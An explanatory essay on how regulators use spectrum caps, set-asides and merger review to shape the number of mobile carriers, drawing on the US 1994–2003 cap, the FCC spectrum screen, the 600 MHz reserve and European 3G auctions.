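# Spectrum caps and merger review as tools for setting the number of mobile carriers

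## How control of radio spectrum lets a regulator choose the number of carriers

Mobile phone companies carry calls and data on radio waves, and each needs its own range of frequencies within the radio spectrum. Because governments decide who may transmit on which frequencies, they have had a say in the number of mobile companies that they don't have in most industries. Since the 1980s regulators have limited how much spectrum one firm may hold, reserved some for newcomers, and blocked mergers or attached conditions to them. The experience has some bearing on AI policy, since training the most capable models also depends on a scarce input, computing power.

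### Spectrum, licences and carriers

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, and a phone in range of both may be unable to decode either signal. States deal with this by licensing spectrum. A licence gives one firm the right to transmit on a block of frequencies in a region or country, usually for many years. The width of the block, in megahertz (MHz), helps determine how much traffic the firm can carry. *Policies Regarding Mobile Spectrum Holdings* (2012), the notice in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reopened its rules on spectrum holdings, takes as a premise that mobile service requires spectrum.

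Many governments at first chose licensees by comparing applications, a method known as a beauty contest. New Zealand switched to auctions in 1989, India in 1991 and the United States in 1993, and Hazlett and Munoz (2010) count at least 25 more countries that have done so since. One argument for auctions is that the firm that can do the most with a licence will tend to pay the most for it. Much of the dispute over caps and set-asides is about when this fails to hold.

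Two carriers with the same total of megahertz may be quite unequal competitors, because some frequencies cover an area better than others. Low-band spectrum, usually meaning anything below 1,000 MHz, travels farther and passes through walls better than the mid-band spectrum above it, so a carrier needs fewer masts to cover the countryside and the insides of buildings. A carrier with no low-band spectrum can still build a network, but it pays for more masts, and the extra cost matters most in thinly populated areas. In a dense city, mid-band spectrum may serve just as well, because the masts have to stand close together anyway to handle the traffic, as the US Department of Justice (2013) explained in a filing to the FCC.

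A carrier is a company that runs its own mobile network on its own licensed spectrum. A mobile virtual network operator (MVNO) sells service under its own brand over a network rented from a carrier. MVNOs can lower retail prices, but they depend on a carrier for capacity and for the wholesale price. A market with three carriers and ten MVNOs still has only three firms deciding how much capacity to build.

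### Caps, set-asides and merger review

A spectrum cap is a fixed limit on how much spectrum one firm may hold in an area. A regulator can apply it to a single auction or to all the spectrum the firm holds. A set-aside is spectrum in an auction that only newcomers or smaller firms may buy. In *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011) show that the two can have nearly the same effect. In their example, a regulator has 40 MHz to sell, faces two incumbents, and wants a newcomer to end up with at least 10 MHz. It can set aside 10 MHz, or it can cap each incumbent at 15 MHz, which also leaves 10 MHz for a newcomer but restricts how the incumbents split the other 30.

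Merger review is the power to block a planned merger, clear it, or clear it with conditions. To block one in the United States, the Department of Justice has to persuade a court that the merger may substantially lessen competition. The FCC must also consent before a licence can change hands. Here the burden is on the firms to show that the transfer serves the public interest, as Loertscher and Marx (2014) explain in *An Oligopoly Model for Analyzing and Evaluating (Re)-Assignments of Spectrum Licenses*. Control of spectrum therefore lets the state stop a merger that competition law alone might allow.

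Caps and set-asides apply when the state hands out licences, and merger review is a poor substitute at that stage. Cramton and colleagues point out that if the authorities could strike down a winning bid after the auction, an incumbent might bid for a licence it expected to lose after review, just to delay its rivals during the proceedings. The Department of Justice added that fixed rules are more practical, because a separate inquiry into every licence sold in a large auction would strain the agencies, and bidders cannot value one block properly unless they know which others they may buy.

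A limit on how many licences one firm can win at auction lasts only as long as regulators also block mergers that would undo it. For satellite radio, the FCC offered two licences and let no bidder win both, which guaranteed two firms at first, but it later allowed them to merge.

### How many carriers a cap allows

If the total spectrum available for mobile service is S and no firm may hold more than a cap of c, it takes at least S/c firms to hold all of it. If each firm needs at least m to run a workable network, there can be at most S/m firms. With 150 MHz in total, a cap of 40 MHz and a minimum of 25 MHz, holding all the spectrum takes at least four firms (150/40 is 3.75, rounded up), and there can be at most six.

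The cap sets only a minimum number of carriers. In this example it rules out three, but it doesn't determine whether there are four or six. To guarantee at least four, a regulator has to set the cap below a third of the total spectrum, here 50 MHz. A looser cap of 60 MHz would still stop two of four equal carriers from merging and keeping all their spectrum, because together they would hold 75 MHz. But they could merge if they sold 15 MHz to the other two, which would leave three carriers, all within the cap.

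These quantities can also change. When a government releases more spectrum, S rises, and an unchanged cap requires more firms. At 200 MHz, the 40 MHz cap requires five. The minimum m depends on technology. The Department of Justice expected carrier aggregation, which combines scattered small blocks into one fast connection, to give carriers much of what had once required a single wide block. The floor on the number of carriers also holds only if the spectrum is in use, because a firm that buys a licence and builds nothing satisfies the cap without adding a carrier.

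A licence also does not make its holder viable. The FCC once reserved a block of spectrum, the C block, for small businesses and let them pay in instalments, and the three largest bidders went bankrupt. In Germany's auction for third-generation (3G) licences, a cap ensured that at least four firms would win. Six did, and about a decade later Cramton and colleagues found four of them still operating. Ford (2013), in *Written Statement of George S. Ford, PhD*, makes this a general objection to caps. As chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a US policy institute, he told a Senate committee that the number of carriers depends on market size, the fixed cost of a network and how hard the firms compete on price, with spectrum as only one input among several. If those conditions support three carriers and the cap is set to produce four, sooner or later a carrier fails, spectrum lies idle or the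 regulator relents.

### What the number does to price

The usual starting point for the link between number and price is the model of the French economist Augustin Cournot. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, and the market price follows from the total. A firm that sells more pushes the price down, but it bears only its own share of that loss, so the more firms there are, the less each one holds back. When all the firms are alike, the result is

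(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / (*n* × elasticity)

where marginal cost is the cost of serving a little more demand, and the elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when price rises by one per cent. Take an elasticity of 1.5. With four carriers the margin is 1/6 of the price, so price is 1.20 times marginal cost. With three it is 1/4.5, or 22.2 per cent, and price is 1.286 times marginal cost. Going from four to three therefore raises the price by about 7 per cent if costs stay the same.

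Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. Four equal firms give an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and three give 3,333. Merger reviewers usually start by adding the merging firms' shares together. If two of four equal firms merge, this gives shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent and an HHI of 3,750.

| Equal carriers | HHI | Margin as a share of price | Price ÷ marginal cost | Price rise if one leaves |
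|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,667 | 11.1% | 1.125 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 13.3% | 1.154 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 16.7% | 1.200 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 22.2% | 1.286 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 33.3% | 1.500 | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1 the same merger raises price by 12.5 per cent, and at 3 by about 3 per cent. The 7 per cent figure also assumes that the merger saves nothing. If marginal cost falls by about 6.7 per cent, the price stays the same. Savings that don't lower marginal cost, such as those from closing a duplicate head office, may raise the merged firm's profit, but in this model they give it no reason to charge less. The Department of Justice applies much the same test to real mergers, asking whether the savings lower the marginal cost of service by enough to outweigh the competition lost.

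Ford accepts the Cournot model but reverses its usual result that more firms mean lower prices. He assumes that every network is full and that a firm with twice the spectrum can carry more than twice the traffic, which the Department of Justice agrees may happen under certain conditions. Splitting a fixed amount of spectrum among more firms then reduces the total traffic the networks can carry, so price rises with the number of carriers. In Ford's illustration, the price with six firms is about as high as under monopoly.

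He says he picked the parameters arbitrarily, and milder ones give a much smaller effect. If doubling the spectrum multiplies capacity by 2.14, then dividing the spectrum among three firms instead of four adds about 3 per cent to total capacity. At an elasticity of 1.5, that lowers the price by about 2 per cent, provided the three firms still choose to sell all of the capacity. The Department of Justice also thinks the advantage of larger blocks tapers off. The argument is persuasive where networks are full and carriers hold narrow slices of spectrum, but it seems unlikely to support a general preference for fewer carriers. The evidence on how prices and investment changed after actual mergers is mixed.

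### When there are too many networks

Most of the cost of a mobile network is fixed, in masts and radio equipment, and every carrier pays for its own. In the Cournot model, each carrier's profit before fixed costs is total revenue divided by (*n*² × elasticity of demand), where *n* is the number of carriers, so it falls roughly with the square of that number. In a market with revenue of $30 billion a year and an elasticity of 1.5, each carrier has $1.25 billion a year to cover its network if there are four carriers, and about $0.8 billion if there are five. If a network costs $1 billion a year, the market can support only four.

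Whether the carriers that do survive are all worth having is another matter. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, argued that when firms must sink a fixed cost to enter, a market open to all can attract too many. They assume that a planner can control how many firms enter but not how those firms then behave. An entrant looks at the profit it will make. Part of that profit comes from customers who were already buying from somebody else, and that part is no gain to society, though the entrant spends real resources to get it. They call this business stealing. In their notation the gain to society from one more firm is

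the entrant's profit + *N* × (price − marginal cost) × (change in each existing firm's output)

and since existing firms sell less after entry, the last term is negative. The firm that just breaks even, and so is willing to enter, makes society worse off.

Free entry can produce far more firms than would be best. With Cournot competition and a straight-line demand curve, their formulas imply that (free-entry number + 1)² = (best number + 1)³. If three firms would be best, seven enter, and the waste comes to 7.8 per cent of all the value the market could generate if there were no fixed costs. If five would be best, thirteen enter.

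Near the best number, though, mistakes matter less, and having one firm too few is worse than having one too many. In the same example, where three firms are ideal, having four loses 0.9 per cent of that potential value and having two loses 1.7 per cent. Consumers do better with every firm added. Their share of the potential value rises from 56 per cent with three firms to 64 per cent with four, and this gain comes out of the firms' profits. A regulator who counts everyone's gains equally would therefore stop at three, while one who counts only consumers would go on to four and beyond.

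Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extended the result to industries with limited economies of scale. But Mankiw and Whinston show that it can reverse when firms sell different products, because a newcomer that widens the choice creates value it can't fully charge for. Free entry can also produce one firm too few because firms come in whole numbers, so a market may stop at one firm where two would be better. Carriers' services are similar but differ in coverage, speed and tariff design, so there is pressure toward both too many and too few carriers.

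The shortage of licences also already limits entry into mobile markets, and a licence fee is the remedy that Mankiw and Whinston suggest for excess entry. Their argument is strongest against a regulator who deliberately creates another carrier by selling it spectrum on favourable terms.

### Foreclosure value

The main argument for still favouring newcomers is that an auction may be unfair to them. Suppose an entrant could earn $80 million from a block of spectrum, while an incumbent could earn only $50 million by adding it to its existing network. If the entrant gets the block and starts a price war, the incumbent will lose $60 million on its current customers. The incumbent will therefore bid up to $110 million. The entrant will drop out at $80 million, and the incumbent will win the block even though it would earn less from using it.

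The Department of Justice calls the $50 million "use value" and the $60 million "foreclosure value". Foreclosure value is what an incumbent will pay for spectrum just to keep a rival from having it. No customer benefits from that $60 million. It measures the profit that high prices protect, so it tends to be largest where competition is already weak. An incumbent may even find it worth buying spectrum and leaving it unused.

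Cramton and colleagues put this into a formula, drawing on earlier work by Jehiel and Moldovanu. An incumbent owns M licences and one more is for sale. Let π(1) be the profit per licence if the incumbent keeps the market to itself, and π(2) the profit per licence if an entrant joins. The incumbent makes (M + 1) × π(1) if it wins and M × π(2) if it loses, so the most it will pay is the difference:

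V = π(2) + (M + 1) × [π(1) − π(2)]

An incumbent will pay more for a new licence the more licences it already holds, because an entrant would reduce the profit on all of them. Suppose each licence earns π(1) = 10 with one carrier and π(2) = 6 with two. An entrant will pay only 6. An incumbent with two licences earns 30 if it wins a third and 12 if the entrant wins it, so it will pay up to 18. With five licences, it will pay up to 30.

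The main reason for preferring a cap or a set-aside to an open auction is that an incumbent can outbid entrants to keep them out of the market. In the model, a set-aside raises as much for the treasury as an open auction. The incumbent wins the open auction at a price of 6, when the last entrant drops out, and entrants bidding against each other in a set-aside also stop at 6. If taking part costs even a small amount, the open auction raises less, because entrants who know they will lose don't bid and the incumbent gets the licence at the minimum price. The model is deliberately simple, with one incumbent and firms that are otherwise identical. With several incumbents, the one that buys the licence protects them all from entry, so each has some reason to let another pay.

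It is hard to establish how often incumbents bid this way, since nobody can see a firm's reasons in its bids. The Department of Justice pointed out that the two largest US carriers, Verizon and AT&T, had 78 per cent of the low-band spectrum and the other two national carriers had almost none, which shows that the largest two could foreclose rivals but not that they did. Marx (2013), in a study that Verizon hosts on its website, replied that the smaller carriers had passed up repeated chances to buy low-band spectrum from other holders. Loertscher and Marx then used a model of the US market, fitted to the carriers' revenue shares, to estimate that Verizon and AT&T held at most 10 per cent more capacity than they would have wanted with no rivals to shut out. That is some evidence against large-scale hoarding, though it comes from a calibrated model and one deal in 2012. ITIF (2015), a Washington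 technology think tank, granted that bids are an imperfect guide to social value but wanted a rigorous assessment of how likely foreclosure was before the FCC acted on it.

A cap can also keep spectrum from the firm that would use it best. If the incumbent could instead earn $90 million from using the block and the entrant $30 million, a set-aside would forgo $60 million in value, and the added competition would have to be worth more than that. Lower prices for the incumbent's existing customers are mostly a transfer from the incumbent to them. That benefit counts in full if the regulator cares only about consumers, but hardly at all if it adds up gains and losses for consumers and firms. Loertscher and Marx find that when all carriers face the same demand, consumers usually do best if each carrier has the same amount of spectrum. When some carriers attract more demand than others, those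 carriers should have more spectrum, and a tight cap would hurt their customers.

Cramton and colleagues accept the point, and would use caps and set-asides only where the extra competition has a real chance of being efficient. But the regulator has to decide this before the auction, without knowing what the extra carrier will cost. A bidding credit, a discount for newcomers, would at least limit that cost. For example, a government could value another carrier at $1 billion and make incumbents outbid newcomers by that much. Regulators seldom do this, and Cramton and colleagues suspect the reason is that many lobbyists would dispute any figure an official published.

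## The US spectrum cap of 1994–2003 and the case-by-case review that replaced it

In 1983 the FCC began issuing two cellular licences in each US market, one to the local telephone company and one to an unaffiliated competitor. Subscribers grew from just over 200,000 in June 1985 to 28 million in June 1995, according to government figures quoted in *Cutting the Cord*, Beckwith's 1999 law-review comment. Calls commonly cost 50 or 75 cents a minute until new carriers arrived. A 1991 rule restricted anyone with a stake in one of a market's cellular licensees from buying into the other, but it could not add a third carrier.

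By 1994 the government was preparing to auction far more spectrum for mobile phones, and the two incumbents in each area were obvious buyers. The FCC responded by barring any firm from holding more than 45 MHz of mobile spectrum in any area.

### How the cap worked

The cap covered three services. Cellular, the original service, had two licensees with 25 MHz each. Personal communications services (PCS), newly licensed around 1.9 GHz, had 120 MHz. Specialised mobile radio (SMR) began as dispatch radio for taxis and delivery vans before Nextel turned it into a phone network, and only 10 MHz of it counted towards the cap. The FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1999) used the resulting total of 180 MHz to test the cap.

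A cellular company could therefore add 20 MHz to the 25 MHz it already had. It couldn't buy a 30 MHz PCS licence in its own area, because that would have taken it to 55 MHz. The FCC wrote the rule as a limit on everyone, but for the largest PCS licences it worked much like a set-aside for newcomers.

A firm could also weaken competition by buying part of a rival. The FCC treated anyone who owned 20 per cent or more of a licensee as holding all of its spectrum. The threshold was 40 per cent for small businesses and rural telephone companies, and in 1999 the FCC raised it to 40 per cent for passive institutional investors too. The FCC also counted a rival's spectrum against a firm that had a contract to manage the rival's service or set its prices, but not against a firm that had only lent the rival money.

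AT&T wanted the FCC to count only stakes that gave the owner control. The FCC refused, because even a minority stake changes what its owner gains from competing. Suppose a carrier owns 30 per cent of a rival and raises its own price. If the customers who leave bring the rival $10 million in profit, the carrier recovers $3 million through its stake, so the price rise costs it less.

Under a 45 MHz cap, at least four firms are needed to hold all 180 MHz. During the 1999 review, Omnipoint, one of the newer carriers, asked for a cap of 70 MHz, and a group of rural carriers asked for at least 90 MHz. The table shows the most concentrated market each cap would allow, with the HHI calculated from shares of spectrum.

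| Cap | Fewest carriers | Their holdings (MHz) | HHI by spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 MHz | 4 | 45, 45, 45, 45 | 2,500 |
| 55 MHz | 4 | 55, 55, 55, 15 | 2,870 |
| 70 MHz | 3 | 70, 70, 40 | 3,519 |
| 90 MHz | 2 | 90, 90 | 5,000 |

The FCC rejected a 90 MHz cap because it could bring back the cellular duopoly. It was also wary of a 55 MHz cap, which would still require four carriers but could leave the fourth with only 15 MHz and little chance of becoming a serious competitor.

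The FCC made an exception for rural areas, raising the cap there to 55 MHz in 1999. Sparsely populated areas couldn't support many networks, and much of their spectrum had no other likely user. A higher cap would let a rural cellular company partner with a PCS licensee and perhaps bring PCS to places that would otherwise not get it.

### The 1999 review: how much is a fourth carrier worth?

The law required the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years and to drop any that competition had made unnecessary. In 1998 the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), which largely represented the incumbents, asked the FCC to stop enforcing the cap. The Personal Communications Industry Association (PCIA), which represented newer carriers, wanted to keep it.

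The incumbents had a reasonable case against the cap. Prices were falling, customers were switching carriers, and some cities had as many as seven networks. The incumbents also said they would need more spectrum for 3G, and that the antitrust authorities could deal with harmful mergers. PCIA pointed to market shares. At the end of 1998, the two original cellular carriers still had about 86 per cent of subscribers nationwide, although the newcomers had plenty of spectrum. Chicago's HHI, measured by customers, fell from 4,119 to about 3,360 in the year to January 1999 but was still very high.

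The two sides also disagreed about how much each additional carrier lowered prices. Economists hired by Bell Atlantic, an incumbent, found that prices fell sharply when a third carrier entered a market, with little or no further decline after a fourth or fifth. PCIA submitted a study by the Yankee Group, a research firm, with the opposite result. In New York, the average price per minute fell 18 per cent after the first PCS carrier entered as the market's third carrier, and another 30 per cent after the second PCS carrier entered.

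The FCC found the Yankee Group's figures more convincing. They are weaker evidence than they look, because prices were falling across the country as carriers moved to digital networks, so some of the drop in New York would have happened anyway. But the FCC also argued that a fourth carrier could bring benefits besides lower prices, such as the group calling that Nextel offered.

The FCC also cited a game-theory model by the economist Reinhard Selten. In the model, firms are certain to form a cartel if there are four or fewer of them. The probability falls to 22 per cent with five firms and about 1 per cent with six. The FCC didn't claim that the model fully described mobile markets. The cap guaranteed only four carriers, which would have been too few to prevent a cartel if the model had been fully accurate.

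The FCC also had practical reasons for wanting a fixed limit. Its power to review licence transfers didn't cover the purchase of even a large minority stake if control didn't change. The FCC considered lifting the cap only in markets with, for example, five or more working networks, but feared that each carrier there would try to merge before its rivals did, since the first merger might be approved and the next one blocked.

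The cap survived, but support for it was thin. Gregson reported in *FCC Keeps Spectrum Cap for Urban Markets* that Commissioner Michael Powell said his vote "took a hard sell". Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth saw no need for the rule and trusted the antitrust agencies to deal with abuses.

### Repeal

Two years later Powell was the FCC's chairman, and the new Bush administration wanted to abolish the cap. In a letter to him, the NTIA (2001), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, accepted that the cap might have been useful while competition was getting started, but argued that most cities now had more than four carriers and the rule only limited their capacity. As an example of the harm, it cited the network congestion during the attacks of 11 September 2001, six weeks earlier, when many people couldn't get a call through.

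In November 2001 the FCC voted 3–1 to end the cap on 1 January 2003. It also raised the limit to 55 MHz everywhere until then, to help carriers that were short of capacity in the busiest cities (FCC 2001).

The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), which set out the reasons for repeal, found only four cases of a carrier at the limit in the 50 largest metropolitan areas. It also concluded that a carrier needed less than 45 MHz to run an efficient network. *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001) reported that Verizon, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were at 45 MHz in several markets, so some carriers may have been short of spectrum. But the FCC could have granted those carriers waivers under the existing rules.

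The FCC's main argument for ending the cap was that competition had made it unnecessary. By the end of 2000, 75 per cent of Americans lived in a county with five or more carriers, although some of those carriers served only part of the county. In the 25 largest markets, the HHI, measured by customers, had fallen by 15 to 25 per cent in two years. The official price index for mobile service fell 12.3 per cent in 2000, while overall consumer prices rose 3.4 per cent. The FCC concluded that it could judge each deal on its merits and would no longer have to block harmless deals just because they exceeded the cap.

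These figures show that competition was strong while the cap was in force, but not that it would stay strong without it. The FCC acknowledged that much more consolidation could do serious harm, and was relying on its own future reviews and those of the Department of Justice to prevent this.

Commissioner Michael Copps, who cast the dissenting vote, doubted that capacity was the real issue. Copps (2001) wrote in *Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, "This is, for some, more about corporate mergers than it is about anything else." He said Wall Street analysts were already picking takeover targets. He would have considered a higher cap, or different caps for different markets.

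He had a point, because a cap can block a merger between two carriers that are each well below it. The small number of carriers at the limit was good evidence that the cap wasn't holding back individual networks, but it was little help in estimating how many mergers the cap was preventing.

### The C block

In late 2001, the 50 largest metropolitan areas had an average of about 40 MHz of licensed spectrum on which nobody had launched a service, more than a fifth of the 180 MHz the cap covered. Part of this unused spectrum came from the C block, the 30 MHz of PCS spectrum that the FCC had reserved for small businesses.

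The largest winner in the C-block auction of 1996 was NextWave, a new company that bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licences. The FCC asked for only a tenth of the price up front and let winners pay the rest over ten years. This made high bids less risky, because a bidder would keep the gain if licences rose in value but could default and lose little more than its deposit if they fell. Licence values fell, NextWave couldn't raise the money to build its network, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

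The FCC then cancelled the licences and sold them again for about $16 billion in an auction that ended in January 2001. Most of the winning bidders were existing carriers or their affiliates. But that June a federal appeals court ruled that bankruptcy law barred the FCC from cancelling a licence merely because its holder hadn't paid, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2003. NextWave got its licences back and later sold many of them to Cingular and Verizon.

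Spectrum that the government had reserved for small firms went unused for years in some of the largest cities, and much of it ended up with two of the biggest carriers. The FCC's payment terms were much of the reason. If the FCC had required full payment up front, bids would have been lower, and probably fewer firms without the money to build networks would have bid. But the FCC would still have had to guess which newcomers could survive.

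### From six national carriers to four

The US had six national carriers in 2001: AT&T Wireless, Cingular, Nextel, Sprint, Verizon and VoiceStream, which soon became T-Mobile. Several had grown by buying or swapping licences in places where they had none. The cap allowed this because it applied to each area separately, and such deals didn't reduce the number of carriers a customer could choose from. All six held licences in 40 of the 50 largest metropolitan areas, and five did in the other ten.

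After the cap ended, the national carriers began to merge. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in October 2004 for about $41 billion and later took the AT&T name. Sprint merged with Nextel in August 2005, which left four national carriers.

Smaller carriers also lost market share. According to the FCC (2014), they had about 21 per cent of subscribers at the end of 2003 and 3 per cent ten years later. The national carriers' share rose from about 79 per cent to 97 per cent over the same period, although their number fell from six to four.

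The two mergers would have fared quite differently from each other under the old rule, so the repeal can't be blamed equally for both. On the day of the vote, analysts had named Cingular and AT&T Wireless as a likely pair and suggested that Nextel might merge with almost anyone.

The cap would have been a serious obstacle to the merger of Cingular and AT&T Wireless. Where AT&T Wireless had 45 MHz, the merged company could have kept at most 10 MHz of Cingular's spectrum, even under the looser 55 MHz limit. Where the two firms owned both of the original cellular licences, those licences alone totalled 50 MHz. The companies could still have merged, but they would have had to serve their combined customers with much less spectrum or sell some customers too. The deal would have been worth far less to them, and they might not have attempted it.

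Sprint and Nextel would have had much less trouble with the cap, so its repeal probably made little difference to their merger. Sprint used PCS spectrum and Nextel used SMR, of which no more than 10 MHz counted towards the cap. If Sprint had a 30 MHz licence in an area, the merged company's total would have been 40 MHz, which was within even the original limit. Sprint's holdings varied from place to place, so it might have had to sell spectrum in some areas. As late as 2014, though, it held 28 per cent of PCS spectrum, or about 34 MHz of the original 120 on average.

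The cap also guaranteed only four carriers, not six, and four is the number the country had after 2005. Had the FCC kept the cap, the limit would probably have risen anyway, because the FCC had promised in 1999 to reconsider it whenever it released new spectrum for 3G. At most, repeal removed a barrier to one of the two mergers, and it didn't oblige regulators to approve either. The Department of Justice and the FCC reviewed both and approved them, after requiring Cingular to sell assets in some local markets.

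### The spectrum screen

The FCC adopted a spectrum screen to review the Cingular deal. If a buyer's holdings would exceed the screen, the FCC looks more closely at the deal but doesn't automatically forbid it. It set the screen at 70 MHz, a little over a third of the spectrum then suitable for mobile service, and compared it with the total the buyer would hold in each local market after the deal. If the total was below the screen, the FCC usually had no further concern about spectrum. If it was higher, the FCC examined how many rivals would remain in that market and whether they had the capacity to take on customers if the merged firm raised its prices. It could then approve the deal, block it or ask for a sale.

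In its 2014 order, the FCC kept the trigger for its spectrum screen at roughly a third. The screen is weaker than the cap in two ways. The cap of 45 MHz was a quarter of the spectrum it covered, so it required at least four carriers, whereas a limit of a third requires only three, even if the FCC never lets a firm exceed it. The FCC can also let a firm exceed the screen whenever it thinks the deal is good for the public.

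A threshold set as a fraction of available spectrum has one clear advantage over a fixed number, because it rises as new spectrum is added. By 2014 about 580 MHz was suitable and available for mobile broadband. Under a 45 MHz cap, using it all would have required at least 13 carriers, more than any country could support. A one-third threshold came to about 193 MHz. The drawback of a fraction is that somebody has to decide which spectrum is "suitable". In its 2014 order, the FCC added several bands to the total, including 89 MHz originally meant for educational broadcasting. Those 89 MHz alone let every carrier hold about 30 MHz more before the FCC took a closer look.

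Counting all megahertz equally also hides differences in quality. Only 134 MHz of the total was low-band spectrum. Verizon and AT&T together had more than 90 per cent of the original cellular band and about 72 per cent of the 700 MHz band. Holdings were more even in the higher-frequency PCS band, where AT&T had 29 per cent, Sprint 28, T-Mobile 22 and Verizon 16. So a carrier could be well below the overall screen and still have most of the best spectrum in an area. The FCC therefore said it would give extra weight to low-band holdings when it reviewed a deal that increased them.

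### The 600 MHz reserve

The 2014 order also brought back something like a set-aside. The FCC was about to hold the incentive auction, in which it would buy frequencies in the 600 MHz band from television stations and sell them to mobile carriers. It expected this to be the last large release of low-band spectrum for the foreseeable future. The FCC thought Verizon and AT&T might buy most of it partly for its foreclosure value, the benefit of keeping spectrum from rivals, who would then have few other chances to catch up.

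The FCC decided to reserve up to 30 MHz in each area for carriers without large low-band holdings there. The reserve would take effect only once bids were high enough to cover the cost of the auction, including payments to the television stations, so that eligible carriers still had to pay their share. The FCC also restricted resale of the licences for six years. Without such a limit, a newcomer could have bought reserved spectrum cheaply and sold it straight to the carriers the rule was meant to exclude. The FCC's chairman by then was Tom Wheeler, who had campaigned against the spectrum cap as head of CTIA.

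When the auction ended in 2017, T-Mobile was the largest buyer. It spent about $8 billion and won around 45 per cent of the spectrum sold, which gave it low-band coverage across the country for the first time. AT&T spent less than $1 billion and Verizon bought nothing.

T-Mobile's gain can't all be due to the reserve. The auction sold 70 MHz in most of the country, so Verizon and AT&T could have competed for at least 40 MHz of it, but they showed little interest. Perhaps they already had enough low-band spectrum, in which case T-Mobile might have won much of the same spectrum in an open auction. But the reserve may also have changed how they bid. Buying spectrum to keep it from a rival makes sense only if the rival can't get other spectrum instead, and a rival could still buy up to 30 MHz that Verizon and AT&T weren't allowed to buy.

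## How many 3G licences to issue: Britain, Germany and France

The US cap only set a minimum number of carriers. European governments had more direct control over the number in 2000, when they began licensing spectrum for 3G networks, which would give phones fast internet access. A carrier without 3G would struggle to keep its customers, so the number of licences would largely determine the number of carriers. Britain sold one more licence than it had carriers, and Germany let the bidding decide how many to issue. France offered four licences at a set price and took about nine years to award the last one.

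### Britain adds a fifth licence

When planning for the 3G sale began in 1997, Britain had four carriers: Cellnet, One-2-One, Orange and Vodafone. An international treaty had already fixed the amount of spectrum for 3G, so the government only had to decide how to divide it. *The Biggest Auction Ever* (Binmore and Klemperer, 2002) is an account by two economists who led the team advising on the sale.

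Most of the spectrum came in twelve blocks, each a pair of 5 MHz channels, one for signals to the phone and one for signals from it. These could make four licences of three blocks, six of two, or five of mixed sizes. Fewer, larger licences allow a better service but mean less competition.

The incumbents wanted the auction to determine the number of licences, and many officials liked the idea. Binmore and Klemperer objected that phone customers don't bid for licences. A licence is worth more to a carrier with fewer rivals, so bidders will pay extra for a concentrated market. For the same reason, the government could have raised more money by selling fewer licences. Instead, it decided to sell as many as it could while keeping each one large enough for a viable business, and to limit each bidder to one.

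For some time, engineers advised that the available spectrum had room for only four licences. The incumbents already had masts, brands and customers, so newcomers would expect to lose and might not bid. The team therefore designed an "Anglo-Dutch" auction, in which the price would rise openly until five bidders remained, who would then make secret bids for the four licences. An incumbent can always top a rival's open bid but has to guess at a secret one, which gives a weaker bidder some chance.

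Then the engineers found room for a fifth licence. At least one had to go to a newcomer, so the government switched to a simpler auction with open bidding throughout. Six licences would have guaranteed two newcomers, but the planners saw a substantial risk that none of the six would be large enough to attract a newcomer.

The government also reserved licence A, the largest, for newcomers, in case they did not want the smaller ones. A newcomer would need years to build a national network, so the government tried to make the incumbents offer roaming, which would let the newcomer's customers use an existing network at a regulated price. One-2-One and Orange challenged this requirement in court and won, but the government later won on appeal. Before the appeal was decided, Vodafone and BT, which by then owned all of Cellnet, voluntarily agreed to offer roaming.

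Thirteen firms took part in the British auction, nine of them newcomers. The bidding lasted from 6 March to 27 April 2000 and raised £22.5 billion. The press had predicted £2–5 billion.

| Licence | Spectrum | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (newcomers only) | 3 paired blocks + 5 MHz unpaired | TIW | £4.4 billion |
| B | 3 paired blocks | Vodafone | £6 billion |
| C, D and E | 2 paired blocks + 5 MHz unpaired each | BT, One-2-One, Orange | About £4 billion each |

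TIW belonged mostly to Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate. Its licence, A, was larger than Vodafone's licence, B, but cost £1.6 billion less because no incumbent could bid for it. That difference is a rough estimate of what the reservation was worth to Hutchison. The estimate is probably too high, since the incumbents would have had less reason to bid up the price of licence B if they could also have bid for A. With five licences and four incumbents, a newcomer would have won a licence anyway, so the reservation only ensured that it got a large one.

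Critics said the carriers would recover the £22.5 billion by charging customers more. Binmore and Klemperer reply that if the government refunded the fees ten years later, the carriers would have no reason to cut prices, because they would already be charging whatever earned them the most. A large fee could still leave a firm too short of cash to build its network, but by the summer of 2001 at least four of the five winners, including TIW, had arranged the funding they needed. Hutchison's network opened as Three and remained a separate carrier until it merged with Vodafone in 2025.

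### As many licences as incumbents

Three months after the British auction, the Netherlands copied its design to sell five licences in a market with five incumbents. The strongest potential newcomers, including Hutchison and Deutsche Telekom, partnered with Dutch carriers instead of bidding against them. Only one small newcomer, Versatel, took part. Telfort, an incumbent, threatened in a letter to sue Versatel for damages if it kept bidding, and Versatel stopped. The sale raised less than €3 billion, against a government forecast of almost €10 billion.

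The table gives the results of nine European auctions, from Klemperer (2002), *How (Not) to Run Auctions*.

| Country | Date | Licences on offer | Bidders | Winners | Revenue per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mar–Apr 2000 | 5 | 13 | 5 | €650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 | 6 | 5 | €170 |
| Germany | July–Aug 2000 | 4 to 6 | 7 | 6 | €615 |
| Italy | Oct 2000 | 5 | 6 | 5 | €240 |
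| Austria | Nov 2000 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 6 | €100 |
| Switzerland | Nov–Dec 2000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | €20 |
| Belgium | Mar 2001 | 4 | 3 | 3 | €45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 | 3 | 3 | €45 |
| Denmark | Sept 2001 | 4 | 5 | 4 | €95 |

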